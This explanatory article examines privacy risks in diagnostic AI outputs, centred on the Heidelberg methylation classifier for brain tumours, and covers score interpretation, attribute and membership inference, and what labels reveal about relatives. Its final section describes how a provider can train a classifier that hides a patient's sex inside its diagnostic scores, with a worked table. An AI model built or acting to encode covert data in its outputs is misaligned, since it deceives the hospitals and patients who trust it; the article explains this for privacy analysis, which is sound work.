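# Patient privacy and the outputs of diagnostic AI models

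## What a diagnostic classifier returns and who handles the result

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that assigns a patient's scan, tissue sample or record to one or more disease classes. It returns a label, usually with a score between 0 and 1 for each class it covers. Many hospitals send the data to an outside company or institution (the provider), which runs the model and sends back a report. The report is health information about the tested patient. Because developers build these models from the records of earlier patients (the training patients), the output can also expose information about them.

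The Heidelberg classifier for tumours of the central nervous system (CNS), the brain and spinal cord, illustrates most of this. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), Heidelberg University and its hospital developed it with a children's cancer centre, and laboratories have used it online since 2016. It uses DNA methylation, the small chemical marks (methyl groups) on DNA that help control which genes are active. Each cell type has its own pattern of marks. A tumour keeps part of the pattern of the cell it grew from and adds its own changes (Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues, 2025, *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*). The combination is stable enough to separate tumours that look alike under a microscope.

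Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues report in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (2026) that the classifier's online platform had analysed more than 160,000 profiles by October 2024. The trade publication LabMedica gave a figure above 180,000 in *New NHS Partnership Expands Access to Epigenetic CNS Tumor Classifiers* (2026). It also reported an agreement to bring the classifier into National Health Service genomic laboratories across England, free for children for three years.

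### One sample, out and back

When a surgeon removes part of a brain tumour, a neuropathologist examines the tissue in the hospital's pathology laboratory, and for many patients nothing leaves the building. Ontario Health's *DNA Methylation–Based Classification for Central Nervous System Tumours* (2025) treats the methylation test as an addition to conventional diagnosis and estimates that about 716 people a year in Ontario have primary tumours that are hard to classify without it. The Heidelberg group's early caseload also leaned towards rare tumours, difficult cases and children. So the patients whose data leave the hospital are often the ones with the most unusual diagnoses.

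If the pathologist wants the test, the laboratory picks a region rich in tumour cells and extracts the DNA. In *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018) aimed for at least 70% tumour cells and used about 250 nanograms of DNA per sample. A chemical treatment converts unmethylated cytosine, one of the DNA letters, but leaves methylated cytosine unchanged, so a chip can tell the two apart at hundreds of thousands of positions. A scanner reads the chip and writes two raw data files, one for the red signal and one for the green.

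The hospital uploads those two files. The calculation does not need the patient's name, so a laboratory can send a sample code and keep the key that links it to the patient. The files hold far more data than the label requires. Version 11 of the classifier used 10,000 positions, while the larger of the two chips in use at the time measured about 850,000. Some of the extra data is useful, since the same signals also yield a plot of which stretches of chromosome the tumour has gained or lost.

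The provider's software checks the quality of the data, runs the classifier and writes a report. The research group was the first provider. Since 2022 a spin-off company, Heidelberg Epignostix, has offered the classifier as a diagnostic tool, according to DKFZ's *AI-supported molecular cancer diagnosis for brain tumors*. According to an Epignostix product leaflet (2025), the report includes the tumour class, the chromosome plot and a prediction about MGMT, a gene whose methylation affects whether a common chemotherapy drug will work. The leaflet also mentions a version that hospitals can install on site.

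Parties other than the hospital and the provider may also handle the patient's data. If the provider rents servers from a cloud company, that company has the patient's file and result on its hardware, though it plays no part in the diagnosis. Basel University Hospital's EpiDiP, a comparable service, has run one of its two public instances on a rented virtual server. Some hospitals send the tissue itself to an outside laboratory. According to a sample report from JAX, a US research institute with a clinical laboratory, JAX extracts and processes the DNA, then runs the files through the Heidelberg group's classifier. One sample can also go to several classifiers. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches in a glioma-enriched FFPE stereotaxic biopsy cohort* used Heidelberg's website, the US National Cancer Institute's Methylscape and EpiDiP to classify its samples.

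The report then goes back to the neuropathologist, who weighs it against the microscope findings and genetic tests and writes the diagnosis. The treating clinician uses that diagnosis to decide on treatment and talks to the patient. Treatment can depend heavily on the result. In a German study of children with newly diagnosed tumours, Sill and colleagues looked at 96 tumours that pathologists had first reported as high-grade (fast-growing) gliomas. The classifier placed 22% of them in a lower-grade subclass with a score of at least 0.9.

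### Where the number comes from

The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each vote for one class. The share of votes for a class is not the probability that the tumour belongs to it. Tumours that get 60% of the votes for a class might nearly all belong to it, because the other trees scatter their votes. A second model therefore converts vote shares into calibrated scores that match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the tumours that score 0.9 for a class should belong to it.

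Version 11 covered 91 classes, 82 of tumours and nine of non-tumour tissue, and the 91 calibrated scores for any sample add up to 1. Capper and colleagues proposed a default threshold of 0.9 for accepting a class, so when a class is accepted, the other 90 scores total at most 0.1. On their reference tumours, a threshold of 0.84 gave the best balance between catching true members of a class and rejecting others, while 0.96 gave the fewest false assignments. Choosing 0.9, between the two, was partly a judgement.

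Scores split between closely related classes. Capper and colleagues give the example of a glioblastoma (a fast-growing brain cancer) that scored 0.6 for one subclass, RTK I, and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No single score is near the 0.9 cutoff. But the six subclasses form a family, and because a tumour can belong to only one of them, their probabilities can be added. The family scores 0.93, which passes. For the subclass, the group applied a lower cutoff of 0.5, which they call arbitrary, and reported RTK I.

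Al Sharie and colleagues describe a stricter reading, in which a score between 0.50 and 0.89 supports the family only, so the same tumour would be recorded as a glioblastoma with no subclass. The label changes even though the six scores stay the same, because the rule for interpreting them is different. The review therefore recommends that laboratories state the classifier version, the threshold and the level of the match in every report. It also means that someone with the scores has more information than someone with only the label.

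Version 12.8, the latest published version, has 184 subclasses, grouped into 142 classes, 75 families and 33 superfamilies. Sill and colleagues trained it on 7,495 profiles and tested it by cross-validation, predicting each fifth of the profiles with a model trained on the other four fifths. The top-scoring subclass was correct 95% of the time. Most mistakes were between sibling subclasses, many of which currently make no difference to treatment. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the scores and the true classifications, was 0.028, where 0 is perfect. Sill and colleagues kept the 0.9 threshold, partly because it is easy to communicate, and applied it at the family level, although no subclass needed a threshold above 0.77 for the best balance of errors.

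These figures describe profiles that the developers selected and checked, and routine samples are messier. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* (Tralongo, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2026) lists tissue quality, the share of tumour cells, the type of chip and the make-up of the reference set among the factors that affect a score. Sill and colleagues also acknowledge that their data under-represent low- and middle-income countries. A calibrated score of 0.9 is well supported for a good sample of a well-represented tumour, but it deserves less trust if the sample is poor or the tumour type is rare in the training set.

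Tralongo and colleagues stress that a low score is not a negative test either, because the DNA may be of poor quality, the sample may contain too little tumour, or the tumour type may be missing from the reference set. Capper and colleagues generally discarded scores below 0.5 and treated those between 0.5 and 0.84 as a hint to follow up. For example, if a sample scored 0.75 for one rare tumour type, they would sequence a gene that is often altered in that type.

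The label also depends on the classifier's version. Sill and colleagues took 97,213 tumour profiles that scored at least 0.7 for some subclass in version 12.8 and ran them through version 11, where only 79,749 (82%) reached 0.7. The other 17,464 gained a confident label in the newer version from the same files. Anyone who keeps a raw file can therefore get a more confident diagnosis from it years later without asking the patient for anything.

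Single-label classifiers, whose classes exclude one another, typically return scores that add up to 1. Many diagnostic models are multi-label instead, because a patient can have several findings at once, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. A multi-label chest X-ray model gives each finding its own score and threshold, and the scores need not add up to 1. The difference matters for privacy because every score in a multi-label result is a separate piece of health information, and several may concern conditions that no clinician had asked about. In a single-label result, a score of 0.93 for one class leaves 0.07 for all the rest, and those small scores mostly show how close the case came to the other classes.

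### Three ways a result can expose someone

The simplest risk is that somebody reads the tested patient's result. This takes access but no technical skill, so the reader could be someone on the staff of the hospital, the outside laboratory, the provider or the cloud company, or an intruder into any of their systems. Even the label alone may indicate a prognosis. Sill and colleagues plotted survival for 80 patients with ependymoma and 171 with medulloblastoma, two kinds of brain and spinal tumour, and the curves differed between subclasses. Many of those subclasses had fewer than ten patients, so the exact curves are uncertain, but anyone who looks up the subclass can still find them.

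Somebody can also deduce facts that the result does not state, which researchers call attribute inference. Here the small scores start to matter. In 2018 the Heidelberg website printed only scores above 0.3 in its report, but users could download the full list. *Epigenetic landscape reorganisation and reactivation of embryonic development genes* shows what a full list is good for. The researchers took the scores for the high-grade and low-grade subclasses of one tumour type, astrocytoma with a mutation in an IDH gene, and computed

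$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{high-grade score}}{\text{low-grade score}}\right)$$

as a continuous measure of how malignant the tumour is. Take two invented patients who both score 0.95 for the low-grade subclass, one with 0.04 for the high-grade subclass and the other with 0.0004. A report that prints only scores above 0.3 would look the same for both. The measure comes to about −3.2 for one and −7.8 for the other. In this case the extra fact is clinically useful and the researchers wanted it, but the arithmetic works equally well for someone with no business knowing.

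The remaining risk is to patients whose records were used to train the model. Models often return slightly more confident scores for these records than for new ones, so a person who already holds somebody's record can submit it and use the score to infer whether it was in the training data. This is called membership inference. The differences tend to appear in scores very close to 1, where ordinary scores bunch together, so researchers often spread the scores out by converting them to logits, ln(p/(1−p)). Scores of 0.99 and 0.999, for example, become 4.6 and 6.9. Anyone with an account can attempt this without breaking into a server, and Epignostix offers a research platform free for academic and scientific use.

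How much a person's membership in the training set reveals depends on the model. Anyone who holds a person's tumour methylation profile already knows that the person had a tumour, so membership in the Heidelberg classifier's training set reveals less, perhaps a link to a particular hospital or study. If a model takes ordinary blood counts and all its training patients came from an HIV clinic, membership reveals an HIV diagnosis.

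Data from a patient's diagnostic test can be used to train later versions of the classifier. Epignostix's *Molecular Tumor Classification* describes the Heidelberg classifier as a locked model, with parameters that stay fixed after release, so uploading a profile does not change the version that analyses it. But the platform's licence agreement let users share their data for further development, and user uploads supplied about 11% of the 7,495 profiles used to train version 12.8, or roughly 820.

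## Working out what a result says about the patient being tested

An outsider who sees a diagnostic result usually knows something else about the patient, such as an age, a hospital or a reason for the test. What the result means depends on that other knowledge. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is easiest to use with odds: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The rule is

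$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before the result} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a result turns up in people with the disease than in people without it.

### From a score to a probability

Suppose developers calibrate a classifier that sorts lumps into malignant and benign, using cases of which half are malignant. Of the cases that score 0.9, 90% are malignant, so the odds of malignancy are 1 to 1 before the result and 9 to 1 after it. A score of 0.9 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.

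Suppose a screening clinic uses the same classifier, and only 1% of the people it tests have a malignant lump. The odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, a probability of 9/108, or about 8%. Counting people gives the same answer. If 9% of malignant cases and 1% of benign ones get a score of 0.9, then among 10,000 people, 9 of the 100 with a malignant lump get this score, and so do 99 of the other 9,900. A patient who scores 0.9 therefore probably has cancer if tested at the first clinic, but probably doesn't if tested at the screening clinic.

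Logits shorten the sum, because multiplying odds is the same as adding logits:

$$\text{logit}(\text{new probability}) = \text{logit}(\text{score}) + \text{logit}(\text{new rate}) - \text{logit}(\text{calibration rate})$$

Here that is 2.2 − 4.6 − 0 = −2.4, which converts back to 8%. The correction assumes that malignant lumps get the same spread of scores in both clinics, and that benign lumps do too. This assumption can fail, for example because screening tends to find smaller and earlier cancers, which a classifier may score lower.

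With many classes, the outsider multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its frequency in patients like this one to its frequency in the calibration set, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a tumour might score 0.75 for type A and 0.25 for type B. The outsider knows that the patient is 70, and that type B is ten times as common at that age as in the calibration set, while type A is equally common in both. The products are 0.75 and 2.5, which rescale to 23% and 77%, so type B is now the more likely diagnosis.

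Pathologists make the same correction informally. Capper and colleagues warn that scar-like tissue near a tumour can score above 0.9 for a class of brain tumour that occurs in infants. They disregard a high score for that class unless the patient is an infant with a tumour in a cerebral hemisphere. Someone who reads the file without knowing this would assume the label is correct.

### How much information a result can hold

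Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A yes/no diagnosis therefore gives at most 1 bit on average, and a label chosen from 184 subclasses gives at most log₂(184), or about 7.5 bits. These maximums apply only when every answer is equally likely, which does not happen in practice. In the screening clinic above, even a perfect yes/no answer would give 0.08 bits on average.

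One patient's result can reveal much more or less than the average, though. An answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. In the screening clinic, 99 people in 100 would get "benign", which carries almost no information, and one would get "malignant", which carries 6.6 bits. A label that only one tested patient in a thousand receives carries about 10 bits. This exceeds the 7.5-bit limit because that limit applies to the average over all patients. People with rare tumours therefore reveal the most through the label alone, and they are over-represented among the patients whose samples hospitals send out.

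A full list of 184 scores can carry far more information. If the scores are rounded to two decimals and still add up to 1, there are roughly 2²⁶¹ possible lists, so the upper limit is about 261 bits. A real list carries much less, since nearly all the scores are close to zero and some of the variation comes from tissue quality. The calculation only shows that the list could contain extra facts. For one tumour type, researchers have found an important extra fact in the scores.

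### Malignancy from two scores

The continuous grading coefficient for IDH-mutant astrocytoma is the natural logarithm of the high-grade score divided by the low-grade score. In *Epigenetic landscape reorganisation and reactivation of embryonic development genes*, Ghisai and colleagues split it into low (below −4.5), medium, and high (above 4.5) groups. Since e^4.5 is about 90, a tumour falls in the low or high group only if one score is more than about 90 times the other. If the two scores add up to nearly 1, the cutoff is at about 0.989 for one and 0.011 for the other.

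A report can therefore show a confident low-grade label for a tumour that belongs in the medium group. The two invented patients both scored 0.95 for the low-grade subclass, but the one with a coefficient of −3.2 falls in the medium group and the one with −7.8 falls in the low group.

Ghisai and colleagues defined the groups using tumours from the CATNON clinical trial, where the classifier identified 412 of 430 tumours as IDH-mutant astrocytomas. Median survival was 3.4 years in the high group and 6.9 years in the medium group. More than half the patients in the low group were still alive when follow-up ended. The researchers chose the cut-offs from how the scores behaved, without looking at survival. The groups also separated patients by survival in two other datasets, and in the trial they still did so after adjustment for age, sex, treatment and the established markers of grade.

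This is good evidence about groups but only weakly predicts one person's outcome. Median follow-up in the trial was about four and a half years, so the figure of 6.9 years depends on the patients it followed longest. The trial also enrolled only adults whose tumours pathologists had already judged to be anaplastic, meaning fast-growing. Still, an outsider would not need to do any of the mathematics, because Ghisai and colleagues offer a free web tool that computes the coefficient from the classifier's output.

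The high-grade label also hints at treatment. Tralongo and colleagues stress that it does not settle the tumour's official grade, which depends on microscope findings and specific genetic changes. But *Updates on diagnostic and prognostic molecular biomarkers of CNS tumors* (2026) notes that the high-grade class does not fit with grade 2, and that doctors use grade to decide who is a candidate for IDH inhibitors, drugs that block the mutant enzyme. The main trial of these drugs tested them in grade 2 tumours, so an outsider could guess that a patient with the high-grade label is a less likely candidate.

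A label can be informative about a tumour's grade even when it gets the tumour type wrong. *Loss of global DNA hypermethylation is prognostic in IDH-mutant and 1p/19q-codeleted oligodendrogliomas* (2025) examined 69 oligodendrogliomas that the classifier had matched best to a subclass of astrocytoma, a related tumour. Among those with clinical data, pathologists had graded 17 of the 19 "low-grade astrocytomas" as grade 2 and 19 of the 21 "high-grade astrocytomas" as grade 3. The numbers are small, and the researchers selected these tumours because of the mismatch.

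The coefficient does not carry over to other tumour types. *TET CpG sequence-context-specific DNA demethylation shapes progression of IDH-mutant gliomas* (2026) reports that the coefficient's developers had to train a new model for oligodendroglioma, using methylation values at 168 positions instead of the classifier's scores. Somebody with only the scores could not run that model, but a provider that keeps the uploaded file could.

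### Labels that point to relatives

Some labels imply that the tumour has a particular mutation. Capper and colleagues treat a match to the IDH-mutant glioma family as proof of an IDH mutation, while Tralongo and colleagues treat it as supporting evidence that a direct test must confirm. In most patients this mutation arose in the tumour, so it has no bearing on relatives. But an inherited mutation is present in cells throughout the body, and the patient's parents, siblings and children may carry it too.

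The clearest case is medulloblastoma, a tumour of the cerebellum that mostly affects children. The Heidelberg classifier reports a label for the subgroup in which a growth-signalling pathway called Sonic Hedgehog (SHH) is overactive. Capper and colleagues recommend testing the gene TP53 in every SHH medulloblastoma because they saw more cases of Li-Fraumeni syndrome than expected. People with this syndrome are born with a faulty copy of TP53 and have a high risk of developing cancers early, including sarcomas, breast cancer and brain tumours.

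The SHH label raises the probability of the syndrome from about 1% to about 8%. These figures come from a cohort of 1,022 medulloblastoma patients cited in *Pre- and Post-Zygotic TP53 De Novo Mutations in SHH-Medulloblastoma* (Azzollini, Schiavello and colleagues, 2020). In that cohort, 1% of all patients and 8% of those with SHH tumours had a TP53 mutation linked to the syndrome, and every patient with the mutation had an SHH tumour. *Molecular stratifications, biomarker candidates and new therapeutic options*, a 2020 review, gives a much higher figure of about 20%. But the same review says 14–20% of SHH patients have a damaging inherited mutation in any gene, so TP53 alone is unlikely to account for 20%. The 8% looks more reliable as an average.

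Age changes the estimate, as in the example with types A and B. *Cancer Predisposition Syndromes and Medulloblastoma in the Molecular Era* describes a study of 397 patients in which SHH tumours with a TP53 mutation occurred almost only between the ages of 5 and 18. The probability is therefore above 8% for a ten-year-old and well below that for a baby. In a baby, an outsider would suspect other genes. The 2020 review reports that 21% of infants with SHH medulloblastoma have mutations in PTCH1 or SUFU, which cause Gorlin syndrome, a condition that also predisposes people to skin cancer. The classifier separates infant SHH tumours from those of older patients, so the label itself helps to narrow down the gene.

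Counting every known predisposition gene gives a higher share, which has grown as researchers have found more genes. Rees, Gianferante and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of pathogenic germline variants in pediatric medulloblastoma survivors*, write that earlier studies put it at up to 20% of SHH patients. Capasso, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic Predisposition to Solid Pediatric Cancers*, report 40%, from a study that identified a further gene, ELP1. A *Conference Report* on a 2025 meeting about the cerebellum gives a figure of over 40%. An SHH label in an old file therefore suggests more about the family now than it did when the laboratory filed it.

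The figures also depend on which patients a study includes. Rees and colleagues sequenced 160 medulloblastoma survivors of all subgroups. They found a harmful variant in a dominant cancer gene, one where a single faulty copy is enough to raise the risk, in 12.5% of them, against 5% of a comparison group. None of the survivors had a TP53 mutation, likely because patients with SHH medulloblastoma and an inherited TP53 mutation rarely survive. Bailey, André and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Trials in High-Risk Medulloblastoma*, describe 37 such patients, of whom only 16% were free of relapse and other serious events after five years and none survived long term. The comparison group was also biased, because it consisted of cancer-free adults with an average age of about 62, which leaves out people whom a faulty gene had already made ill.

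The label is even weaker evidence about a relative, because some patients' mutations are new rather than inherited. Azzollini and colleagues offered testing to three SHH patients whose tumours had abnormal p53, the protein that TP53 encodes. One family declined, and the other two children both had TP53 mutations that neither parent carried. In one boy, the mutation was in only some of his cells. In an international database, 3 of the 14 medulloblastoma patients with known inheritance had new mutations.

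These numbers allow an estimate of the family's risk. If 8% of SHH patients have the mutation and 11 in 14 of those inherited it, the chance that one of a patient's parents carries it is about 6%. Each sibling has half that chance, or about 3%. The estimate is crude because the inherited share comes from only 14 patients. But an insurer or employer who read "SHH medulloblastoma" in a file and concluded that the patient's brother had Li-Fraumeni syndrome would be wrong about 97 times in 100. A 3% risk is still far higher than that of a child picked at random, and the brother may not know about it. In a study that Capasso and colleagues describe, only five of 11 medulloblastoma patients with inherited TP53 mutations had a family history of cancer.

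A second tumour type is much stronger evidence of an inherited mutation, and a report that names it is nearly equivalent to a genetic test result. Suwala, Stichel and colleagues (2020), in *Primary mismatch repair deficient IDH-mutant astrocytoma (PMMRDIA) is a distinct type*, separated a small group of aggressive tumours from the other IDH-mutant astrocytomas. Patients with these tumours have faulty mismatch repair genes, which normally correct errors in copied DNA. According to *IDH mutant high-grade gliomas* (2025), the inherited mutation is one of the features that characterise the type. The median age at diagnosis is 14 and median survival is 15 months.

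The label nearly amounts to a diagnosis of an inherited defect. *IDH-mutant gliomas in children and adolescents* describes the 32 patients in the original study as having "proven or suspected" inherited defects. Some had Lynch syndrome, which *Mismatch repair protein mutations in isocitrate dehydrogenase (IDH)-mutant astrocytoma and IDH-wild-type glioblastoma* links to gastrointestinal, endometrial and ovarian cancers. Others had constitutional mismatch repair deficiency, a recessive condition in which both copies of a repair gene are faulty. A child normally inherits one copy from each parent, so in these families the label can suggest that both parents carry a faulty copy.

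For most brain tumours, the label adds less to what an outsider could already guess. In *Germline Predisposition in Pediatric Central Nervous System Tumors*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 108 young Korean patients not selected for family history. They found a harmful or probably harmful inherited variant in 17 (15.7%), and in nine of these nobody had suspected one. The 15.7% is a reasonable starting probability for a young person with any brain tumour, but it may be too high, because the variant's effect on brain tumour risk is uncertain in five of the 17 patients and the researchers did not confirm the variants with another laboratory method.

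### Findings nobody asked about

A doctor might order a chest X-ray to check for pneumonia and get back 14 yes/no findings from a multi-label model, including an enlarged heart and a possible lung nodule. This result has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible values, so it can hold up to 14 bits of information, almost twice the limit for a single label out of 184. Everyone who handles the pneumonia result also handles the other 13 findings.

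Many of those extra findings will be wrong. If each of the 14 has a 5% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 51% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure. By Bayes' rule, the extra findings also deserve less trust than the one the doctor was looking for. The patient's cough and fever, which prompted the X-ray, already made pneumonia fairly likely, but nothing comparable had raised the probability of a nodule. A later reader of the record, such as an insurer, may see 14 findings in the same format with no sign of which one prompted the test.

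The brain tumour classifier is a single-label model, but its report contains more than that label. The chromosome plot that Capper and colleagues describe marks 29 cancer-related genes, and the same upload yields a prediction of the patient's sex. The laboratory compares this prediction with the sex in the hospital's records to catch mix-ups. For a transgender patient, or one with an unusual set of sex chromosomes, the prediction could disclose something the patient has told very few people.

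### Repeated results and the request itself

Two results from the same patient can show how the disease is changing. Ghisai and colleagues included a Dutch study of patients who had at least two operations for IDH-mutant astrocytoma, more than six months apart. The classifier labelled 4 of 93 astrocytomas from first operations as high-grade, compared with 45 of 116 from later operations. Someone who sees a low-grade label one year and a high-grade label three years later can tell that the disease has probably become more dangerous, even without clinical notes.

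A change of tumour type can also reveal past treatment. Capper and colleagues report that medulloblastomas keep their methylation pattern when they return. They also describe tumours resembling glioblastoma that surgeons removed as suspected recurrences from patients who had earlier had radiotherapy for medulloblastoma. A medulloblastoma label followed years later by a glioblastoma label therefore suggests that the patient had radiotherapy and then developed a new tumour.

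Some changes in a patient's result have nothing to do with the disease, because a newer version of the classifier can label the same file differently. To interpret a change correctly, an outsider needs to know which version produced each report, or needs both raw files and a single classifier to run on them. The provider can do this more easily than almost anyone else. The need for surgery also still limits repeated profiling. Tests for tumour DNA in spinal fluid would make it much easier to follow a patient over time, but Tralongo and colleagues describe these as investigational.

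A request for a test can reveal something about a patient before any result exists. A chest X-ray request reveals little, because many people have one. A request for a brain tumour methylation test means that a surgeon has taken tissue from the patient's brain or spine and that the pathologist suspects a tumour. A minority of samples turn out not to contain one, but the request alone raises the probability of a tumour from very low to high. A second request suggests that the disease has come back, or that a doctor thinks it has.

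Follow-up orders can reveal a classifier's result. A laboratory that follows the Heidelberg recommendation orders TP53 testing after an SHH label, and a middling score for one rare type can prompt it to sequence the BRAF gene. A sequencing company or billing department can infer the result from these orders without seeing the classifier's report. Hiding the scores does not prevent this inference, though it is imperfect because doctors also order both tests for other reasons.

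### Evidence of harm from disclosure

The most direct evidence on work comes from an experiment reported in *Selection BIAS* (Martinez, White and colleagues, 2016), in which actors applied for jobs with about 120 retail managers in the United States. Some wore a hat reading "cancer survivor" and mentioned cancer on their CVs. Roughly a fifth of them got a call back, compared with more than a third of the applicants who gave no sign of cancer. Because the researchers controlled who disclosed, the difference is hard to explain by illness or missing skills. But the study was small and covered only shop jobs, and employers don't usually learn about an applicant's cancer from a hat.

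Larger studies of employment cannot isolate the effect of an employer knowing the diagnosis, because fatigue, disability and early retirement contribute to cancer survivors' higher unemployment along with discrimination. *Cancer survivors and unemployment* (2009), by de Boer, Taskila and colleagues, pooled 36 studies with 20,366 cancer survivors and 157,603 healthy people. It found unemployment of 33.8% among the survivors and 15.2% among the others, with a pooled relative risk of 1.37.

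The best-known figures on discrimination in insurance and family life concern Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. *Perceptions of genetic discrimination among people at risk for Huntington's disease* (Bombard, Veenstra and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 233 Canadians who had no symptoms but came from affected families. About 40% reported discrimination: 29% in insurance, 16% within the family and 7% at work. Respondents cited family history as the reason more often than a genetic test result. A stranger could likewise read a label such as SHH medulloblastoma as a sign of family risk without any genetic test.

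These are self-reports that nobody checked against insurers' decisions. Huntington's disease is also an extreme case, because nearly everyone with a fully expanded copy of the gene eventually becomes ill, whereas the labels above indicate risks of a few per cent for most relatives. Canada has since passed a law against genetic discrimination, so the insurance figure may be out of date there.

A randomised trial of the psychological harm from learning a genetic risk had fairly reassuring results. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, randomly assigned 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease to learn or not learn whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk. Over a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who got their results,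 carriers were more distressed about the test than non-carriers. The participants had volunteered and received genetic counselling, whereas a sister who learned about Li-Fraumeni syndrome from a leaked file would have done neither.

These four studies show that employers may act on a cancer history and that many people in families with a serious inherited disease report unfair treatment. None of them followed people whose results had leaked from a hospital, laboratory or provider, so they do not give a rate of harm per leaked result, which someone assessing a provider would want to know.

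## Checking whether a result carries facts nobody asked for

An SHH label points to a TP53 mutation because the two are medically linked, and a doctor could explain the link to the patient. Other deductions have no such explanation. Someone with a model's output, some background on the patient and a computer may be able to deduce a fact that the diagnosis doesn't imply, such as a gene variant or the patient's race. A provider could also design a model's scores to carry such a fact.

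### A warfarin dose and a patient's genes

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference. VKORC1 alone explains about 27% of the variation in dose, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. Researchers have therefore built models that predict a patient's dose from these genes, age, height, weight, race and other medications.

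Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, ran a model of this kind backwards. They fitted it to 2,644 patients from an international database and held out 853 others for testing. They imagined an outsider who has the model, published figures on how common each gene variant is and how far the predictions tend to miss, some background on one patient, and that patient's stable dose. The clinic settled on this dose after repeated blood tests, so it comes from the patient's treatment and not from the model.

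The outsider enters each possible genotype into the model in turn and compares the predicted dose with the real one. A genotype gets more weight the closer its prediction is to the real dose and the more common the genotype is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 3 mg a day for a patient with two copies of a low-dose variant, 4 mg with one copy and 5 mg with none. Suppose also that the three genotypes are equally common and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mg. If the patient takes 3 mg, the weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, which rescale to probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%.

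In the study, this method identified the correct VKORC1 genotype for up to 58% of patients. Always guessing the most common of the three possible genotypes would have been right for 36%. For CYP2C9, the method did no better than always guessing the most common genotype, which was right for 75%. Its accuracy for VKORC1 was only about three percentage points higher on the patients whose data had trained the model than on the 853 others, so most of what it revealed applied to anyone with a known dose.

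### Guessing without the model

The 36% is a weak comparison, though, because an outsider who knows a patient's dose could probably beat it with a table from a medical journal and no model. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a separate regression directly on the patients' data to predict the genotype, and it was right about five percentage points more often than the backwards method. Someone with a similar database would therefore have little use for the dosing model. The model helps an outsider without such a database, which is a realistic case because researchers often publish a model and keep the data private.

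*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) raises the general objection that these attacks may only be imputing, or filling in a missing entry from patterns in the rest of the data. When Jayaraman and Evans re-ran earlier attribute inference methods, several often did worse than always guessing the most common value.

They then compared guesses made with and without a model. They trained a neural network on 50,000 patients from the records of 441 Texas hospitals to predict which of 100 surgical procedures each had undergone. Their outsider knew everything in a record except the patient's ethnicity, and also had some complete records of other patients from which to learn how ethnicity correlates with the other details. The outsider had to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from 10,000 candidates. Random picks would be right 28% of the time.

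| Complete records the outsider holds | Correct picks without the model | With the model's scores | With the model's internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the model made no clear difference, since the gaps in the first row are within the margin of error. With 50 records, access to the internal values (the activity of the network's individual units) doubled the success rate. The scores helped much less, and most of their gains across the experiments were within the margin of error. Internal values had an even larger effect in a second experiment on US census records. An outsider with 500 records who tried to pick out Asian people was right 25% of the time without the model and 82% of the time with its internal values alone.

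The test that follows from this is a subtraction:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with background and result} - \text{best accuracy with background alone}$$

Both guesses must use the same background, and the second must be the best one available, so 36% would not do for warfarin. For a diagnostic result, it helps to add an intermediate guess that uses the background and the label but not the scores. A label of prostate cancer reveals the patient's sex, and no change to the model could prevent that, but a hospital or provider can reduce what the scores reveal beyond the label.

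Jayaraman and Evans point out that a patient harmed by a correct guess won't care whether it came from the model or from population statistics. The source does matter for choosing a remedy. They removed the records most exposed to the attack, about 39 on average, from the training data and retrained the network, but about 23 of them were still exposed. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can change the model, didn't help either. The patients who remained exposed were exposed because the model had captured a pattern in the population, so withdrawing their data would not have protected them.

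In their experiments, a model helped most when the outsider had little data and could inspect the model's internals. Those two conditions rarely occur together in hospitals. The provider can inspect its own model's internals but usually has plenty of data, and someone who reads a leaked report has only the scores. The exception is a model that its developers have published in full, because anyone can then combine its internals with a patient's record.

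### A provider that hides a second answer in the scores

All of this assumes that the provider trained the classifier only to diagnose. But Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) showed in *Honest-but-Curious Nets* how a provider can train a classifier to answer the stated question correctly and encode the answer to a different question in the same scores.

The simplest version combines two classifiers. Suppose one decides whether a lump is benign (0) or malignant (1), and the other decides whether the patient is male (0) or female (1). The provider multiplies the first answer by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, adds the results, and returns the sum as the malignancy score.

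| Diagnosis | Sex | Score returned |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (0) | Male (0) | 0 |
| Benign (0) | Female (1) | 0.2 |
| Malignant (1) | Male (0) | 0.8 |
| Malignant (1) | Female (1) | 1 |

The hospital applies a cutoff of 0.5 to the score and gets the right diagnosis every time. The provider, or anyone else who knows the code, can read both the diagnosis and the sex from the same score. The weights must differ, because equal weights of 0.5 would give the two middle rows the same score. If the two classifiers make mistakes, the combined score is about as accurate on each question as the separate classifiers.

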